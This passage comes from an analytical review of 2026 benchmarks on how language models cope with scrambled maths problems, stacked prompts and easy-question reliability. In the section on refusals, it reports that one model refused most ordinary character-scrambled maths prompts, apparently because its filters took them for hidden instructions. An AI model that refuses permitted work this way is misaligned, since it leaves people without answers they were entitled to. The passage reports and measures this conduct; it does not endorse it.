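Balunović and colleagues had expected little contamination because they had already modified the competition problems and varied their parameters. An answer memorised from an original problem would often be wrong for both wordings, so the check could not measure a drop in scores from a familiar original. It suggests that rewording a difficult problem lowers scores only slightly when the model has not memorised a solution.

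The low scores make this weaker evidence than it seems. Eight of the 12 models solve less than 13% of the problems, so they could not have lost many points. Even o1-mini starts from 27%, so its 4-point loss would be 15% of its score if the loss were real. The check also doesn't help compare model sizes, because Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B both solve just 4.5% of the problems before any rewording.

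## The strongest models of 2026 on altered problems

The strongest models of 2026 lose little accuracy when a program scrambles the text of a competition problem, but they still occasionally miss easy questions that they usually get right. Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks published that year. It includes little direct evidence about size, because the developers of the leading models do not publish parameter counts.

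### Thirteen ways to scramble a problem

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 changes of four types to problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with 30 problems a year.

| Type | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | Double negations, opposites, or meaningless wrappers around words | "the least prime" becomes "the not not least not not prime" |
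| Two problems mixed | Alternating lines, words or characters from two problems, of which the model should solve one | "Let Let *p* *ABCD* be be the a" |
| Reversals | Sentences in reverse order, words in reverse order, or each word spelt backwards | "prime number" becomes "emirp rebmun" |
| Grids | Text in a zigzag, around the edge of a rectangle, or in rows or columns that alternate in direction | Every second row runs from right to left |

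A program makes each change and can undo it exactly, so the mathematics stays the same. Each prompt, except those with double negations, explains the change and tells the model to restore the original problem before solving it. This gives the models extra work, though Golikov and colleagues consider it trivial for a person with pen and paper.

Golikov and colleagues tested three closed models, with eight attempts per problem, and five open ones, with 16. Averaged over the 13 changes, accuracy fell 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the open models, it fell 47% for Qwen3 30B and 53% for NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron 7B, and the worst average drop was 54%. These are probably relative drops, because the paper also mentions drops of up to 100% on single changes, which could be percentage points only if an open model had solved every original problem.

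With 60 problems, a difference of 40 points or more between models is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Gemini is less certain, and a ceiling effect may make both models' drops look negligible.

All the models did fairly well on substitutions. The open models did worst on changes that break words into separate characters. Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama 70B both fell to 0% on tasks such as mixing two problems character by character, so 70 billion parameters were not enough to prevent complete failure.

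Gemini had trouble with one of these changes too. On the 2024 problems, it scored 99% when the text ran along rows in alternating directions but 65% when it ran down and up columns. Qwen3 30B scored 16% on the row layout and about 1% on the column layout. Every second row still reads normally in the row layout, while the column layout breaks up every word. A loss of 34 points on one of 13 changes lowers the average by 2.6 points, so the column layout may account for about a third of Gemini's overall drop.

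Memorisation may have helped the closed models. The AIME problems and their solutions were online well before these models appeared, and every change can be reversed to recover the original wording. A model that has memorised a problem only needs to decode enough of the text to recognise it. New numbers would have prevented this, but Golikov and colleagues kept the old ones so that arithmetic errors would not complicate the results.

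The token limit also affected the scores. Every answer had to fit into 32,000 tokens, and an unfinished answer counted as wrong. When the text ran around a rectangle, Nemotron 7B averaged 27,000 tokens per answer and solved no problems, so many of its attempts probably ran out of room. But Qwen3 30B averaged 13,000 tokens on the column layout and still solved almost none, so the limit does not explain every failure.

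The contrast between closed and open models is weak evidence about size, because GPT-5.4 ran at its highest reasoning setting and some of the open models are more than a year older than the closed ones. Only the two Nemotron models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, come from the same family. The smaller one had an average drop of 53%, and no open model had one above 54%, so the larger one cannot have done much worse. Golikov and colleagues do not discuss whether the larger model did better.

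### When a refusal counts as a wrong answer

Claude 4.6 Opus had an average drop of 52%, almost the same as Nemotron 7B, but for a different reason. It refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to hide forbidden instructions, but they did not test this.

They counted refusals as failures. If a model refuses a share *r* of the altered prompts and answers the others with accuracy *C*, its altered accuracy is

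*B* = (1 − *r*) × *C*

Suppose a model solves 95% of the original problems, refuses half of the altered ones and solves 95% of the rest. Its accuracy on the altered problems is 47.5%, a relative drop of 50%. A second model that also solves 95% of the originals, but answers every altered problem and gets 47.5% right, has the same drop, although only the second model has shown any difficulty with the altered text.

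Counting refusals as failures is reasonable for someone who needs an answer. But a refusal is easier to notice than a wrong number, so the two failures carry different risks. The drop is a misleading measure of whether a model can still solve the problem, because it combines ability with willingness to answer.

Leaving the refusals out would create the opposite bias. Claude mostly refused prompts with scrambled characters, which were also the hardest for the open models, so its accuracy would be measured on an easier set. A fairer comparison would report *r* and *C* separately and score the other models only on the prompts Claude answered.

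Refusals could also distort a comparison by size, because safety training and filters can differ between models in a family. If a developer put a stricter filter on its largest model, that model would look less robust even if it could decode the text perfectly.

### Several problems in one prompt

Golikov and colleagues also gave models several unaltered AIME problems in one prompt and scored only the last answer. All five open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem when they had solved others first. The closed models' accuracy fell less, but cost limited the tests of these models to prompts with either one problem or four.

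Golikov and colleagues call the decline "scale-invariant" among the open models. Their results show that it affects both large and small models, but this does not establish that size makes no difference, especially with five models from four families.

They propose that the errors occur because earlier problems draw attention away from the current one. They measured this in the three smaller open models, because their hardware could not handle the 70- and 120-billion-parameter ones. When three problems came before the last, the middle and late layers gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems and solutions. If all four solutions were about equally long, this earlier material made up at least three quarters of the mathematical text, so its share of the attention was much smaller than its share of the text. To show that this attention causes the errors, an experiment would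 have to block it and check whether accuracy recovers.

### Sixteen correct answers out of sixteen

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, written for a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

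The questions form 136 variant groups of four. As Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains, each group has an initial question and three versions with different wording, objects or layout but the same logic. Kelly and colleagues calculate two scores from these groups:

- **Family pass@4** is the lenient score, for which one success is enough.
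- **Family pass⁴** is the strict score. A group counts only if the model succeeds in four attempts at each of its four questions, which makes 16 correct answers.

The difference between the two scores, the Family Reliability Gap, ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across 18 models. In a selection of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lenient score is at least 98.5%, so their gap is nearly equal to the share of groups in which a model makes at least one mistake.

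The top five models answer 96% to 98% of questions correctly on single attempts, and all reach 100% on the lenient score. Their strict scores average 85.8%. The table combines Faisal's figures with the order of the top three from *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). The two ranges in the last column contain the only values compatible with that order and the average.

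| Model | Single attempts | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.3% | 85–92% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 82–88% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 96–98% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | – | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 models | – | 18.6% |

Even a very consistent model would have a strict score this far below its single-attempt accuracy, because the strict score requires repeated success. If Astra's errors were independent, its chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. Its actual rate is 92.4%, so its errors cluster in a few groups. In the groups it fails, it gets an average of about 29% of the answers wrong (2.2% divided by 7.6%), or between four and five out of 16. Astra seems to have persistent weaknesses on a small number of tasks rather than a small risk of error on every task.

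Repetition can also turn a modest difference in single-attempt accuracy into a wide gap in strict scores. If errors are independent, models with single-attempt accuracies of 98% and 90% would have strict scores of 72% and 19%.

A model can fail a group by answering the same question differently on two attempts, so the strict score does not measure the effect of altering a question. Kelly and colleagues also define pass⁴ for single questions, which requires four correct answers to one wording. Comparing the two scores would help, but the group score would be lower even if the variants had no effect, because it requires four times as many correct answers. Estimating the drop properly would require comparing the initial questions with their variants on equal numbers of attempts.

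The selection of questions makes the models look less reliable than they would on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five earlier models failed it at least once in four attempts. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd to people. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters had to solve each initial question in the final set, and the raters' average accuracy was 90.8%, below the top models' scores on single attempts.

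Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image. Visual perception errors make up 73% of the wrong answers, with 31% involving positions, directions or paths and 23% involving miscounted objects. A low strict score may therefore reflect poor vision more than sensitivity to wording, which limits any comparison with the text experiments on smaller models.

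### Product tiers instead of parameter counts

Kelly and colleagues ask how reliability differs between "smaller and larger model tiers". They test 18 models, including frontier models, which providers sell for the most demanding work, and fast models, which answer sooner and usually cost less. The weakest model's strict score of 18.6% suggests that some models far below the frontier are much less reliable, even though nearly all can solve an easy group at least once.

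Within providers, the order is less clear. Astra leads Sol by only half a point on single attempts. Neon ranks above Carbon, which Faisal calls Google's flagship. Neon's lead on the strict score is between 1 and 7 points. With 136 groups, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points if the two models' results are independent, so the lead could be due to chance. Astra's lead of almost 19 points over Claude Fable 5.2 is more than four standard errors. Providers therefore seem to differ even near the top of the market, as families of similar size did in the experiments on smaller models.

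None of these comparisons shows the effect of adding parameters. A fast model may be faster because it has fewer parameters in total, activates fewer of them for each token, or reasons for less time. Its developer may also have trained it on a larger model's outputs or built it a generation later. Without published sizes, nobody outside the companies can separate these explanations or even confirm that the fast model is the smaller one. Comparing product tiers can help someone choose a product, but a model's tier is only a rough proxy for its size.

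The way the questions were chosen may also exaggerate the difference between tiers. One of the five models used to select them was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from Google's fast range. A question was kept if any of the five got it wrong, so the weakest model probably contributed the most questions, and the benchmark may contain many that are especially hard for fast models. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, this choice could have favoured OpenAI's models.

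### Longer reasoning at a fixed size

Testing a single model at different reasoning settings avoids the problem of unknown model sizes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has three settings (low, medium and high effort) that control how much it reasons before answering. At all three settings, the contest that Ishraq and colleagues entered labelled the model's answers to olympiad problems as robust or spurious, based on their largest drop when the problems were rewritten.

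The counts at each effort setting can be calculated from how often a fixed guess of "robust" or "spurious" was correct, although Ishraq and colleagues did not set out to measure the effect of effort. Accuracy on the original problems is 100% in every case because of the contest's entry condition.

| Effort | Robust, published cases | Robust, hidden cases | Robust, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 of 7 | 2 of 5 | 7 of 12 (58%) |
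| Medium | 10 of 15 | 2 of 3 | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| High | 13 of 15 | 2 of 3 | 15 of 18 (83%) |

The share of robust answers rises with effort, but the samples are tiny. Fisher's exact test gives a P value of about 0.21 for the difference between low and high effort. The test also assumes the cases are independent, although the same problem can appear at more than one effort setting.

The labels for individual problems give less reason to credit longer reasoning. Across the five models in the contest, all but one of the 71 published labels (98.6%) match the most common label for the same problem. Different models never disagreed about a problem, so the exception must come from a problem on which gpt-oss-120b's label changed with effort. The model also has 18 labels on at most 11 problems that it shares with smaller models. At least seven of those labels therefore repeat a problem at another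 effort setting, and none of them changed.

The rise from 58% to 83% therefore seems to come mainly from which problems received labels at each setting. Low effort has fewer published labels than high effort, perhaps because the model solved fewer of the original problems on every attempt. Easier problems tended to be more robust to rewriting in these data. If the problems solved at low effort were easier, they may also have been more robust, and the entry condition could then hide a real benefit of longer reasoning.

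A larger set of labels that Ishraq and colleagues made themselves shows much more disagreement. Only 37 of the 96 problems had the same label in all seven configurations (four small models and gpt-oss-120b at three settings). But these labels failed the quality checks the team had set in advance, so the disagreement may be noise in the labelling.

The contest data show no effect of model size, so they cannot show that longer reasoning has the same effect as size. For gpt-oss-120b, it is unclear from the labels whether more reasoning makes a correct answer less fragile.

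Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved reliability much more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual ones, where most of the remaining errors occur. On visual tasks, a model can misread a picture and then base its extra reasoning on the wrong count.
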